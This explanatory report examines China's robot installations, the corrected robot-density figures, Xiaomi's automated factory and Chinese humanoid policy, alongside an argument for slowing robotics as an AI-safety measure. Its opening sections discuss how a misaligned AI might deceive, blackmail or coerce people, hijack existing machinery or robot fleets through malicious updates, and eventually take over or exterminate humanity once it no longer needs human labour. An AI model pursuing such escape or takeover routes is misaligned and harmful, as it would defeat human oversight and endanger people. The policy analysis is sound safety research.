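# China's automated factories and humanoid robots, and whether any state could slow robotics for safety

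## Why would a state want to slow robotics at all?

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a fixed arm, that moves on several axes and welds, lifts, paints or assembles in automated production. International robot statistics cover these machines, and China installs more of them each year than the rest of the world combined. A lights-out factory, or dark factory, is a plant or production line that runs for long periods with no workers on the floor, though staff may still maintain, supply and supervise it. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape and is intended to work in buildings and use tools designed for people.

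Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts through a physical body, such as a robot, a vehicle or a drone. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a lab to research the safety of these systems, call it physical AI and exclude any AI that acts only through human intermediaries. A humanoid working in an unfamiliar kitchen needs this kind of AI, while a factory arm that repeats one weld all day does not. Developers now train controllers for such humanoids on large mixes of text, images and robot data, much as they train language models.

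Existing safety standards for robots mostly aim to prevent machines from striking workers with dangerous force. The case for slowing robotics as a whole comes from people who worry that advanced AI might escape human control. Their argument rests on how much AI systems still depend on people for physical work.

### The argument from physical dependence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that in such a case the AI would probably lose as well. With the step to policy added, the argument runs as follows:

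1. AI systems run on chips, which need electricity, repair and eventually replacement.
2. At many points in the chain that supplies these things, people do work that no machine can yet do.
3. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running in order to pursue them.
4. An AI that killed or disabled humanity today would therefore wreck its own prospects, and has a reason not to.
5. Robots that could do all of this work would remove that reason.
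6. Slowing such robots keeps the reason in force for longer, and buys time to learn how to make AI safe.

The first two premises describe physical dependence, and the evidence for it is good. AI Impacts puts the working life of data-centre processors at about five to seven years. Making them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with a few key firms at each step. Engineers learned much of the skill on the job, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. The power grid would fail sooner than the chips, because power plants have so many parts that break.

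*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines when this dependence would end. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died, with robots to mine the quartz, etch the chips and maintain the power supply. Cotra reasons that AIs would have to reach that point before killing the last person, or they would not survive either.

Neither AI Impacts nor Cotra recommends slowing robotics. The sixth step appears more plainly in the comments on an article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in his newsletter, *Understanding AI*. Lee had observed that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers. One reader replied that governments should consider banning robots that could: "Let's just make sure the computers still need us to maintain them." Lee himself makes a narrower proposal, which is to keep AI from controlling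 weapons and key infrastructure. The policy that would follow from the premises has therefore had much less scrutiny than the premises themselves, which have careful published defences.

Estimates of how long AI will depend on people are informed guesses, and Cotra and Lee differ by decades in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty. Cotra believes that today's robots are limited mainly by the AI that controls them, which is improving quickly. Lee points to hardware problems such as hands that lack a human's sense of touch, short battery life, and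 joints that wear out, so that the machine has to go back to the factory.

A slowdown would achieve little if Lee is right that the safeguard will survive for decades without help. Cotra thinks it will last only a short time. Her view also implies that better software could make robots already in service far more capable, so a limit on their numbers would have to begin while they still looked harmless.

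Lee expects robots fixed to the factory floor to do 95 to 99% of a job while a person brings them parts and repairs them. He thinks somebody will still have to be present for the last 1% in places such as Chilean mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces. If so, a country can install millions of fixed arms without ending AI's dependence on people, and general-purpose humanoids are the machines to watch. Cotra also guesses that full automation will require a lot of general-purpose robotics, though she thinks specialised machines might account for much of the fall in the human share of work before then. She would track how many people remain necessary. Once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough, so AI's dependence on people would lose most of its value as a safeguard well before the last human job disappeared.

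### Could an AI manage without new robots?

People are the most obvious substitute for robots. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says an AI could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or simply ask. Crime bosses have run their organizations from prison. OpenAI's model GPT-4o made no attempt to recruit anyone, but when OpenAI withdrew it, the number of users who demanded it back surprised the company's researchers.

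AI Impacts answers that the AI would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, across many countries, which is much harder than winning over a chosen few. The AI also couldn't easily practice the work in secret. People may fail to notice that an AI is deceiving them about its aims, but they are likely to notice if it starts making semiconductors. Lee makes a similar argument against Holden Karnofsky, who argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs of roughly human ability could outnumber people and command more resources. In the discussion at *Understanding AI*, Lee replies that a large factory needs a permit and that the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive. Lee adds that recruits would work out that they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government.

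These replies are fairly strong if an AI intends to exterminate everyone soon, but weaker if it intends to rule. Cotra herself thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while people still did key physical tasks. An AI that needs human labour has a reason to keep the labourers alive, but no reason to leave them free. Physical dependence therefore protects specifically against extinction. Even that protection assumes the AI cares about its own future. AI Impacts concedes that an AI without long-term goals might not, although such an AI would also have less reason to seize power.

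Some routes would need few or no workers or robots. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory, and Cotra, in the debate with Lee, does not rule out tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. More modestly, an AI might survive its first years without the whole chip industry by running on a few solar-powered chips while a few robots scavenge more, though it is unclear whether the robots would last long enough without spare parts. Nobody has shown that any of these routes is workable, but if one is, slowing robotics protects much less than the six steps suggest.

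The other substitute is existing machinery. A reader at *Understanding AI* imagined a rogue program in an Amazon warehouse sending goods wherever it chose while staff followed the packing instructions on their screens. The supplement adds that the longer AIs take to become clever, the more robots there will be for them to take over. This point was meant to counter complacency, but it is also a reason to limit how many capable robots enter service.

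### RAND's robot catastrophe

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) for RAND, an American policy research organisation, warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Many robots share the same software, so an attacker who finds one common flaw could hijack them all by sending malicious instructions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which the paper means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, would make such attacks easier to repeat at scale and would let the hijacked robots carry out their orders more resourcefully. The attacker might be a criminal, a terrorist group, a hostile state or the AI itself.

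Their example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which handle a third of US container capacity. Robots, drones and driverless vehicles would carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks nearby, while other vehicles blocked the highways and locomotives blocked the railway. About a million people live or work in the area. Afterwards there might be too few trained people to make repairs, because robots had taken over the trade and people had come to depend on machines that once depended on them.

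Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies as a pyramid. The base is safe design, which includes reliable software, a safe place for a failing machine to stop, and human monitoring at crucial points in every hazardous operation. The next layer is physical security and cybersecurity, to prevent tampering and hacking. The top is law and regulation, ranging from manufacturer liability to outright bans on the riskiest operations or combinations of features.

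Governments could, for example, prohibit AGI in the software that controls mobile robots and require narrow AI that handles only navigation and the task in hand. They could forbid AGI to write or download such software unless a person authorises and supervises it. Robots would take updates only while stationary and over a wired connection at authorised charging stations, and would accept wireless signals only from authorised sources. Other rules would cap speed and grip strength for some uses, or require robots to obey signals to keep away from sites such as refineries. Several of these rules follow the principle that a robot should have no more ability than its job requires, since a robot with limited abilities, such as a vacuum cleaner, can do little harm if hijacked.

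The paper also raises a possible ban on completely autonomous operations that manufacture, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, where the benefits cannot justify the extreme risk. It suggests careful regulation of robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run an AGI, with bans in sensitive settings.

Most of these rules protect the owner's control of the robot, so they would do little to stop an owner from deliberately handing a fleet to an AI, as the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts some AI companies will do. The rule against AGI in controllers comes closer to preserving physical dependence, but the paper still allows an AGI to produce the narrow controller. Alt and colleagues point out that with wired updates, shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may mean visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes, and the rule would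 slow urgent repairs as well as malicious updates. RAND's partial answer is an encrypted channel through which authorised people can steer a robot away from danger.

Vermeer and colleagues find few if any "no regrets" options, meaning ways to restrict combinations of robot abilities without endangering economic competitiveness, and they doubt that inspection could keep up with so many machines. The abilities that make a hijacked robot dangerous also make robots worth buying, and the researchers expect the benefits to outweigh the risks in most settings. Alt and colleagues, who take the dangers at least as seriously, describe benefits such as cheaper houses, food and medicines, machines to do dangerous jobs, and more independence for elderly and disabled people.

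Investors had put close to $19 billion into robotics and physical-AI companies as of mid-2026, according to Häon and Stocking in *The Case for Physical AI Safety*. Black (2025), in *Era of Humanoid Robots Is Here. US Needs Control*, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of nearly a billion humanoids by 2050, though he cautions that most people overestimate what the machines can do now. A critic in the discussion at *Understanding AI* concluded that making AI trustworthy would be cheaper than holding back its use in the physical world. That is probably true if the problem can be solved in time. The case for restraint is that it hedges against the problem not being solved in time, and its cost depends on what a state restrains.

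### Four forms of restraint

A general slowdown would delay all robotics, for instance by withdrawing subsidies or lengthening approvals. It would not require precise definitions of which robots to restrict, but it would slow welding arms as much as humanoids, and most of the robots it delayed would have little effect on how much AI depends on people.

A cap on numbers would let the technology improve while limiting how many robots a country makes or runs. The most detailed example is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, reports that the countries in the agreement let robot production grow by at most a factor of four each year. At that rate, output of a million robots a year would reach 64 million three years later. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots, and a permit for one costs around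 $200,000. This growth is slow only compared with the industrial explosion otherwise expected in the scenario, a hypothesised period of very fast growth in which robots and automated factories build more of both. The reviewer expects the cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, with disputes even over what counts as a robot.

A ban on certain capabilities would prohibit particular abilities, or combinations of them, and leave ordinary machines alone. Examples include RAND's rule against AGI in robot controllers and a proposal to forbid human-level dexterity. The reader who proposed the dexterity ban preferred it to a rule against remote control because an inspector can see a dexterous hand more easily than a wireless connection. Such a ban aims most directly at the work that keeps people necessary, but it would also prohibit some of the most useful robots.

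The remaining form is a ban on factories that run end to end without people. RAND considers it only for hazardous materials. A broader version would require human work at some step in making robots, chips or power equipment, so that none of these could be produced entirely by machines. Many lights-out factories would already comply, because staff still supply and maintain them. The ban would start to constrain them when those jobs were automated, which is also when physical dependence on people would be nearing its end. A factory could technically comply by employing someone just to press a button, but this would provide no protection.

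A state could adopt any of the four through unilateral restraint, where it slows or limits its own robots without a matching commitment from its rivals, or through coordinated restraint, where several states accept limits on condition that the others keep to them. Vermeer and colleagues ask Washington to weigh restrictions on the most capable robots and to consider how to defend the American robotics industry against Chinese dominance. A restriction that only American firms obeyed would make that defence harder and leave other countries' robots as capable as before. The central question is whether any state could slow robotics for safety, alone or by agreement, without losing economic and military ground to a state that carried on.

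## How automated are China's factories?

A worldwide limit on industrial robots would mainly affect China, because Chinese factories now buy most of them. They installed 354,000 in 2025, 20% more than in 2024 and 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). American factories came second with almost 38,500 and Japan's third with 36,219. The IFR is the robotics industry's association, and most comparisons of robot numbers between countries use its figures.

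China leads the world by a wide margin in robot installations and operational stock, but ranks only nineteenth in robot density. These are the three main numbers that the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) publishes for a country. Installations are the robots that factories put to work in a given year, operational stock is the number in use at the end of that year, and robot density is the number in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees.

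### Who buys the robots and who makes them

China's share of world robot installations rose from 32% in 2016 to 54% in 2024, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Roboter-Supermacht China* (2026). Worldwide, installations rose from about 542,000 in 2024 (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*, IFR's statistical yearbook) to 603,000 in 2025 (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, The Next Web). Outside China, they barely changed, from about 247,000 to about 249,000.

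IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10% a year until 2029, and world installations to reach 806,000 in that year. If both forecasts hold, Chinese factories will buy 53 to 64% of all new industrial robots that year.

Electronics makers installed the most robots in China in 2025, at 96,400, according to state news agency Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Car makers installed a record 78,900, up 38%, and metal and machinery firms installed 78,700, up 44%. Together these industries accounted for 72% of installations.

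A year earlier, IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) had identified food, textiles and wood products as new markets for Chinese robot makers. Popa reports that installations fell in two of these markets in 2025, by 37% in food and drink and by 92% in textiles. Textile and clothing firms had installed 5,700 robots in 2024, so a drop of that size would leave fewer than 500. The declines may have occurred because a few large orders ended or because suppliers began to classify their customers differently. Most of China's new robots still go to industries that have used them for decades.

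Chinese robot makers supplied 47% of their home market in 2023, 57% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. Their sales grew by 15% in 2025, to 195,000 robots, but foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27%. In 2024, the Chinese share was 90% in metal and machinery and 59% in electronics, but only 31% in car plants. The record year for car makers therefore probably helped foreign suppliers.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *去年裝設35.4萬台 陸工業機器人冠全球* (2026) that, by the research firm MIR's count, Chinese brands overtook foreign ones in the first quarter of 2026. That is about two years later than IFR's date. MIR counts Kuka, a German-founded robot maker with 9.6% of the Chinese market, as foreign, although the Chinese appliance company Midea owns all of it. If IFR counts Kuka as Chinese, that alone could explain the difference. The article also reports that 2025 was the first year in which China exported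 more industrial robots than it imported.

### How many robots are in use

At the end of 2023 China had 1,755,132 industrial robots in use, according to IFR's *Record 1.7 million Robots Working in China's Factories* (2024). A year later it had 2,027,000, twice as many as in 2021. That was 43.5% of the world's total. Japan was second with 9.7%.

IFR's announcements for 2025 give the number of robots in use worldwide but not in China, where a reasonable estimate is 2.36 million. Chinese factories installed 295,000 robots in 2024, but their stock grew by only about 272,000, so about 23,000 must have gone out of use. If the same number went out of use in 2025, when factories installed 354,000, the stock would have reached 2.36 million. IFR's robot density figure for 2025 gives the same result if the number of manufacturing workers did not change.

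On this estimate, China's lead is growing faster than its 59% share of installations suggests. The world's stock of robots rose by about 416,000 in 2025, to 5.08 million, and China accounted for about four-fifths of the increase. Outside China, roughly two-thirds of new robots only replaced old ones. Chinese factories bought most of their robots recently and have few to replace, so nearly every new one adds to the total, but this advantage will shrink as the robots age.

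The figures for installations are more reliable than those for stock. IFR collects sales data from nearly all robot suppliers, directly or through national associations, including China's. It has to estimate the stock, and the estimate doesn't show whether a robot works three shifts or stands idle. IFR also represents companies that sell robots, and its president, Jane Heffner, is a vice president at one of them, Teradyne Robotics. It has an interest in showing steady growth, but it does publish bad years, such as Japan's 19% fall in 2025.

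### Why China fell from third place to twenty-second

Until 2026, IFR also ranked China near the top for robot density. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third in the world, behind South Korea and Singapore, with 470 robots per 10,000 employees in 2023. Müller gave 567 for 2024, which kept China in third place.

In April 2026, IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* replaced that number with 166 for the same year, 2024, putting China in twenty-second place. IFR had changed its count of China's workers, citing updated labour data from the National Bureau of Statistics, but kept the same estimate of China's robots.

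The blogger ameliakmichael had already identified the probable error in the old count. *China's Robot Density is Overstated* divides the robot stock by the density and multiplies by 10,000 to get the number of workers IFR must have used. For the United States, the result is 12.9 million, which matches official employment figures, and the result for Japan is also close to the official number. For China, it is about 37 million, a number an IFR president had cited in public.

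China's statistical yearbook lists 35.8 million manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units", a category left over from the planned economy that excludes private companies and rural ones. IFR apparently used this figure or one like it, which is far too low for manufacturing as a whole. China's economic census for 2023 found 105 million manufacturing employees across all kinds of employer, plus 18 million self-employed people. Using the 105 million, ameliakmichael calculated a density of 167 robots per 10,000 employees for 2023.

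The close match with IFR's 166 is partly luck. IFR's figure is for 2024, when China had about 270,000 more robots, and it implies around 122 million workers. IFR therefore seems to have included the self-employed, whom ameliakmichael left out. The American total of 12.9 million matches a survey of company payrolls, which does not cover the self-employed, so the comparison is slightly unfair to China. Counting only employees gives China a density of about 225 in 2025, still well below the American 323.

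The blogger inferred this account of the old method without access to IFR's full report, which is behind a paywall. But the account fits the numbers closely, and IFR has since named the National Economic Census as its source.

The most recent robot densities come from IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). The table also includes IFR's installations for 2025 and the stock at the end of 2024. Except for China's, the stock figures are calculated from the national shares in Müller.

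| Country | Installed in 2025 | In use at the end of 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 2,027,000 | 193 |
| United States | 38,500 | about 390,000 | 323 |
| Japan | 36,200 | about 450,000 | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | about 390,000 | 1,066 |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | about 280,000 | 469 |

China has one industrial robot for every 52 people in manufacturing. The United States has one for every 31, and South Korea has one for about every nine. IFR's figure for South Korea fell from 1,220 robots per 10,000 workers in 2024 to 1,066 in 2025, and IFR did not explain the drop. Korean factories installed 30,000 robots in 2025, so the drop more likely came from a new count of workers than from mass scrapping of robots.

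China's robot density rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025, compared with about 24% in North America and 35% in the European Union. If the Chinese market grows as the IFR expects and few robots are retired, China will have around 4 million robots by the end of 2029. With today's workforce, that would be a density of roughly 320, about the current US level.

The stock and density of robots matter to different parts of the argument about restraint. The stock is more useful to a rival that wants to know how much China can make, because two million robots produce the same goods however many people work beside them. Density is more useful for judging how much AI physically depends on people. Chinese manufacturing still employs more than 100 million people, and the country is further from doing without them than the old ranking implied.

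Robot density is still only a rough guide to automation because the IFR doesn't count machinery built for a single purpose, such as a bottling line. A plant full of such machinery could run with few workers and hardly any robots.

A high density is also a poor guide to how advanced the robots are. Chea (2025), in *Korea tops robot charts. But why can't it keep the lead?*, argues that South Korea's robots are mostly traditional industrial systems. Park Chul-wan, a professor of automotive engineering, told her that Korea's heavy use of robots mainly makes it a convenient place for foreign companies to test their products. China has a much lower density but makes more than half of the robots it installs.

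Robot counts have also caused alarm before. A reader of ameliakmichael's post recalled a 1980 *Time* magazine story in which an American professor warned that without robots the United States would keep losing to Japan and its economy would stop growing. Japan became the leading maker of robots, but the American economy kept growing. How much a lead in robots matters depends on what a country does with them, which is hard to judge from national averages.

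### What Xiaomi has automated at Changping

A single factory can be far more automated than the average. The best-known Chinese example is the phone factory that Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, opened in 2024 in Changping, on the outskirts of Beijing. It covers 80,000 square metres and has 11 production lines. It followed a pilot plant in Yizhuang that made about a million folding phones a year.

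According to New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year*, no humans work on the production lines and the factory is "100% automated". Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, made the narrower claim that "100% of the key processes are automated". Xiaomi decides which processes are key, so his statement could be true even if people unload parts, refill machines, replace worn tools and repair faults. New Atlas also describes a small number of people in the factory's control room.

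This evidence supports calling Changping a lights-out factory, but not a factory without workers. A company video of an empty production line doesn't show how long the line stays empty. Judging how close Changping comes to running without workers would require a headcount for each shift, including cleaners, technicians and contractors, and a record of how often someone has to step onto the floor.

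When the factory opened, Xiaomi planned to make 10 million phones a year there. That figure is plausible, though people often exaggerate it. It works out to one phone every 3.2 seconds if the lines never stop, while the popular figure of one phone a second would mean more than 31 million a year. Each of the 11 lines would make one phone every 35 seconds, or almost as many in a year as the whole pilot plant did. Actual output since then may differ from the plan.

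Xiaomi's boldest claims are about the software that runs the plant. In its own account, the company says the system can diagnose equipment faults, improve the production process and "evolve by itself". Lei adds that it can solve problems as well as identify them, which could mean slowing down a drill that is running hot or just calling a technician. Replacing the drill would still take a person or a robot. Xiaomi describes a factory that needs less human judgement, but it is much less clear how far the factory has reduced the need for human repair work.

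Even if the Changping factory ran for a year without anyone inside, it would still depend on people working elsewhere. A reader of the New Atlas article asked how the raw materials arrive "and just how raw are they?" A phone's processor, screen and battery are finished products of other industries, and many people work in those industries and in the mines and power stations that supply them.

### Why people stay in automated factories

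Even a very reliable production line has many failures when it makes millions of products. Suppose a phone goes through 100 automated steps and each step works 99.99% of the time. About 1% of phones will then have a problem at some step. At 10 million phones a year, that is roughly 270 cases a day. These numbers are illustrative, not Xiaomi's. Software can handle many of these cases by repeating the step or rejecting the phone. The rest might include a jammed part or a torn film, which a person can usually clear more cheaply than a robot designed to handle every possible mishap.

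Automated lines also need people when the product changes. A new model has parts of different shapes, so engineers have to refit the grippers, rewrite the programs and test the line. This costs about the same whether the line then makes ten thousand phones or a million. Full automation therefore suits products made in long, identical runs, and phones are close to ideal because they are small, light and nearly all alike. A fully automated workshop that made forty pumps to one customer's design and then sixty to another's would spend most of its time on changeovers.

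Car factories show the difference within a single plant. Chea reports that at Hyundai's main plant in Ulsan, South Korea, robots do all the work on the line that makes car bodies, with nobody in sight, and that such lines have become common. Body panels are rigid and uniform. Cables, seats and trim, which are installed later, are much harder for robots to handle because they bend and vary from one customer's order to the next. After Tesla tried to automate more of its Model 3 production, with poor results, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in April 2018 that the company had automated too much and that the mistake was his.

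The most successful early case is Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots that opened its first fully automated line in 2001. New Atlas reports that by 2003, robots at its factory near Mount Fuji were building about 50 robots a day and running unsupervised for up to a month at a time. Fanuc had the unusual advantage of designing both the product and the machines that assembled it, so it could alter either to suit the other.

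Saying that Fanuc's factory could run for "up to a month" without people is more useful than calling it "fully automated", because it gives a length of time. A similar figure for Xiaomi's Changping factory would show whether Xiaomi has gone further than Fanuc did two decades earlier. New Atlas suggests it may have, because the Changping factory's software improves the process over time, but that doesn't mean the factory can run for longer without people.

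Robots have been assembling robots at Fanuc's factory for more than twenty years without causing an industrial explosion. World robot installations grew from 254,000 in 2015 to 603,000 in 2025, or about 9% a year. Assembly is only one step in making a robot. Other firms still had to make the castings, motors and electronics, and customers had to want the finished robots. An industrial explosion would require automating the whole supply chain, including the repair of the machines.

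One also can't judge how common lights-out plants are in China from its number of "intelligent factories", which Berliner Zeitung puts at more than 43,000. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) sorts these factories into four grades by how extensively they use digital and intelligent systems, and a factory can qualify with thousands of people on the floor. Even if all of China's 2.36 million industrial robots were in these factories, they would average about 55 robots each. Some may well be lights-out plants, but most must still rely heavily on people, or on machinery that IFR does not count.

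## What has China's humanoid robot policy asked for, and what has it produced?

Most of the robots in China's factories are fixed arms. Beijing published a development plan for the robot industry in 2016, but its policy for humanoids is newer. That policy rests on *人形机器人创新发展指导意见* ("Guiding opinions on the innovation and development of humanoid robots"), a nine-page document by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). MIIT dated it 20 October 2023 and published it on 2 November. The ministry expected humanoids to follow computers, smartphones and electric cars as the next product to change how people live and work.

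### The 2023 guidelines

MIIT divided the technology into a "brain", a "cerebellum" and "limbs". The brain is a large AI model that interprets the robot's surroundings and decides what to do. The cerebellum is the software that controls movement. The limbs are the arms, hands and legs. MIIT also wanted a light, strong body and a long-lasting power supply. If someone asks a humanoid to fetch a box from a cluttered shelf, the brain has to find the box and plan the job, the cerebellum has to keep the robot upright while it leans and lifts, and the hand has to grip the box without crushing it.

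For the brain, MIIT asked for training databases, automatic data labelling and, eventually, a single model that handles everything from perception to control. For the cerebellum, it asked for a library of control algorithms and simulated training environments. It also proposed a shared basic robot that any company could adapt, and specialised versions for low-cost interaction with people, precise handwork and harsh conditions.

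By 2025, China was to have breakthroughs in these technologies, a secure supply of core parts, and complete robots of an advanced international standard. It was also to have two or three companies with global influence and two or three industrial clusters. Dang's *China says humanoid robots are new engine of growth* translates another 2025 goal as "mass production", but the Chinese phrase, 批量生产, literally means production in batches, which is a less demanding goal. MIIT gave no number of robots for any year. The 2027 targets are vaguer still: a reliable supply chain, an internationally competitive industry, and humanoids as an important new engine of economic growth.

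MIIT gave priority to using humanoids in dangerous or specialised work, manufacturing, and services to the public. The dangerous work included rescue, handling civil explosives and guarding important sites, where a robot would need to cross rough ground and judge the situation for itself. In manufacturing, MIIT singled out electronics and cars, and wanted humanoids to do assembly, carrying, inspection and maintenance. Services included health care, housework and companionship. MIIT also listed farming and logistics.

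Maintenance matters most for physical dependence, because repairs are among the jobs that keep people necessary.

Safety gets one short paragraph in MIIT's policy. The ministry asked makers to ensure that robots do not harm people or the environment, to protect networks and data, and to assess security risks in the parts, software and algorithms. It also asked for research on ethical risks and faster work on ethical standards. One of the policy's 2025 goals was to explore effective ways of governing the technology. MIIT set no limit on the number of robots or their abilities, and no condition under which a company should stop. It wanted humanoids to be safe enough to sell widely, which is a reasonable aim for an industry ministry but has little to do with slowing robotics.

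### How the guidelines become money

Guiding opinions like these set a direction but carry no budget. MIIT encouraged local governments to write policies suited to their areas, and named a national manufacturing fund, private investors and the stock market as sources of capital. Some of what it asked for appeared at once. Xinhua's *Beijing Establishes Humanoid Robot Innovation Center* (2023), published three days after the guidelines, describes a new company that makers of robots, parts and AI models had set up together. In January 2026, the centre opened a pilot production line for humanoids, which MIIT had also asked for. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that 1,000 robots came off the line.

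Higher-level plans then repeated the instruction. A 2024 policy on future industries listed humanoids among its target products, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Implementation Opinions on Promoting Innovation and Development of Future Industries*. The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) calls for embodied AI to become a new source of economic growth, according to *补上具身智能发展短板* from the Chinese news site Huanqiu. China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* lists embodied AI among the plan's six top-priority future industries.

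In practice, a line in a five-year plan gives lower-level officials a reason to spend. Takayuki Ito, then president of the International Federation of Robotics, said in the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) that thousands of sector and regional plans must now align with the outline.

Shanghai's *Implementation Plan of Shanghai Municipality for the Development of the Embodied Intelligence Industry* (2025), published in English by the Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice, took effect in July 2025. The city wants at least 100 leading companies, 100 uses, 100 leading products and annual industry output above 50 billion yuan by 2027. It offers to pay up to 30% of the cost of a research project, to a limit of 50 million yuan, and gives companies vouchers worth up to 40 million yuan a year for computing power. It also pays up to 20% of the cost of projects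 that put robots to use, and gives companies that sell or lease robots up to 5% of the contract's value. If the city allows both payments for the same deal, it could pay 2 million yuan toward a 10 million yuan deployment and another 500,000 to the seller.

Districts add their own money. In Shanghai, the Minhang District Economic Commission's *闵行区推进具身智能产业创新发展的若干政策措施* (2026) cites the city's plan and offers up to 30 million yuan to develop a core component. Guizhou, a poor inland province with a large data industry, now subsidises companies that record people's movements to train robots, according to China Electronics News (2026). Tianjin Municipal Government's *天津市智能机器人产业创新发展行动方案（2026—2028年）* sets a goal of at least 20 training sites and more than 100 demonstration uses by the end of 2028.

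Subsidies for research, computing, purchases and sales can keep an industry growing for some time before customers want its products at full price. They also make the sales figures harder to interpret, because a company that buys a humanoid in Shanghai may be buying it either for its work or for the grant.

### The deployment programme of June 2026

By 2026 the government had turned from making humanoids to finding work for them. On 9 June, MIIT and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees companies owned by the central government, announced a joint programme of "real-world training". It covers central state firms and ten provinces and cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. In February, the commission had brought such firms together with private companies and universities in an embodied AI consortium, as Xinhua reported in *China's central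 SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026).

Participants had to submit plans by the end of June and must report progress by the end of November, according to *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026). The aim for the end of 2026 is more than 100 valuable uses and about 10,000 robots, though accounts of the second number differ. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) gives it as more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use. The Chinese wording in Xinhua's *实景实训行动启动 人形机器人加速开启“作业模式”* refers only to the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand, so officials could claim success with far fewer than 10,000 robots at work. The tens of thousands of machines mentioned in *Humanoid robots move onto fast track* (Cheng, 2026) are what start-ups hope to reach eventually.

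Beijing Municipal Government's *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, a form that officials sent out with the programme, gives the example of a battery factory where workers plug high-voltage test connectors into finished battery packs and risk electric arcs. The factory makes many models in small batches, so conventional automation is difficult. A humanoid would have to recognise the connectors with 98% accuracy, place them to within half a millimetre, finish each job within 15 seconds and succeed 99% of the time. The example calls for ten robots by November.

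This job suits a humanoid because it is dangerous for people and varies too much for a fixed machine. But a robot that only just met the standard would fail more than twice an hour in 240 attempts, so someone would have to stay nearby unless it could correct its own mistakes. If each of a hundred uses started with ten robots at one site, the programme would employ 1,000 robots. It would reach 10,000 only if each use spread to about ten sites. Applicants accordingly state on the form whether they will copy the solution within their own organisation, across their industry or in other industries.

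The ministries promise to favour successful regions and companies in policies, standards and projects, while provinces and state firms are to provide the funds, as MIIT explains in China Electronics News' *实景实训推动人形机器人从“能用”跨越到“好用”* (2026). Customers can lease robots or pay by use. The programme also covers insurance, rules for people and robots working together, and an "identity card" for each robot. These cards could also help a government enforce a cap on robot numbers, because it would have a record of which robots exist.

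### State Grid's plan

State Grid, the state company that runs most of China's electricity network, is planning the largest reported purchase. Caixin's *Business Brief (April 27)* (2026) reports that the company plans to spend 6.8 billion yuan (about $995 million) on some 8,500 robots in 2026. Li's *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*, citing people familiar with the plan, reports that most of them have four legs. Press coverage often calls them humanoids anyway.

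| Type of robot | Number | Budget (yuan) | Average per robot (yuan) | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 5,000 | 1.5 billion | 300,000 | Inspecting substations and power lines |
| Two-armed | 3,000 | 1.8 billion | 600,000 | Handling equipment and responding to faults |
| Humanoid | 500 | 2.5 billion | 5 million | Working on live power lines |

The remaining 1 billion yuan would go to research and training. Humanoids account for only 6% of the robots but 43% of the equipment budget.

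A human inspector costs State Grid about 300,000 yuan a year, Li reports, and industry executives think a robot makes economic sense once it costs 600,000 to 700,000 yuan. The two-armed robots are already at that price. A humanoid would cost as much as employing an inspector for nearly 17 years. However, crews who work on live lines may earn more than inspectors, and the danger of their work is a reason to pay extra for a robot. Official estimates that each robot would save 500,000 to 800,000 yuan a year look optimistic, because to save that much a robot would have to replace about two people or prevent expensive faults.

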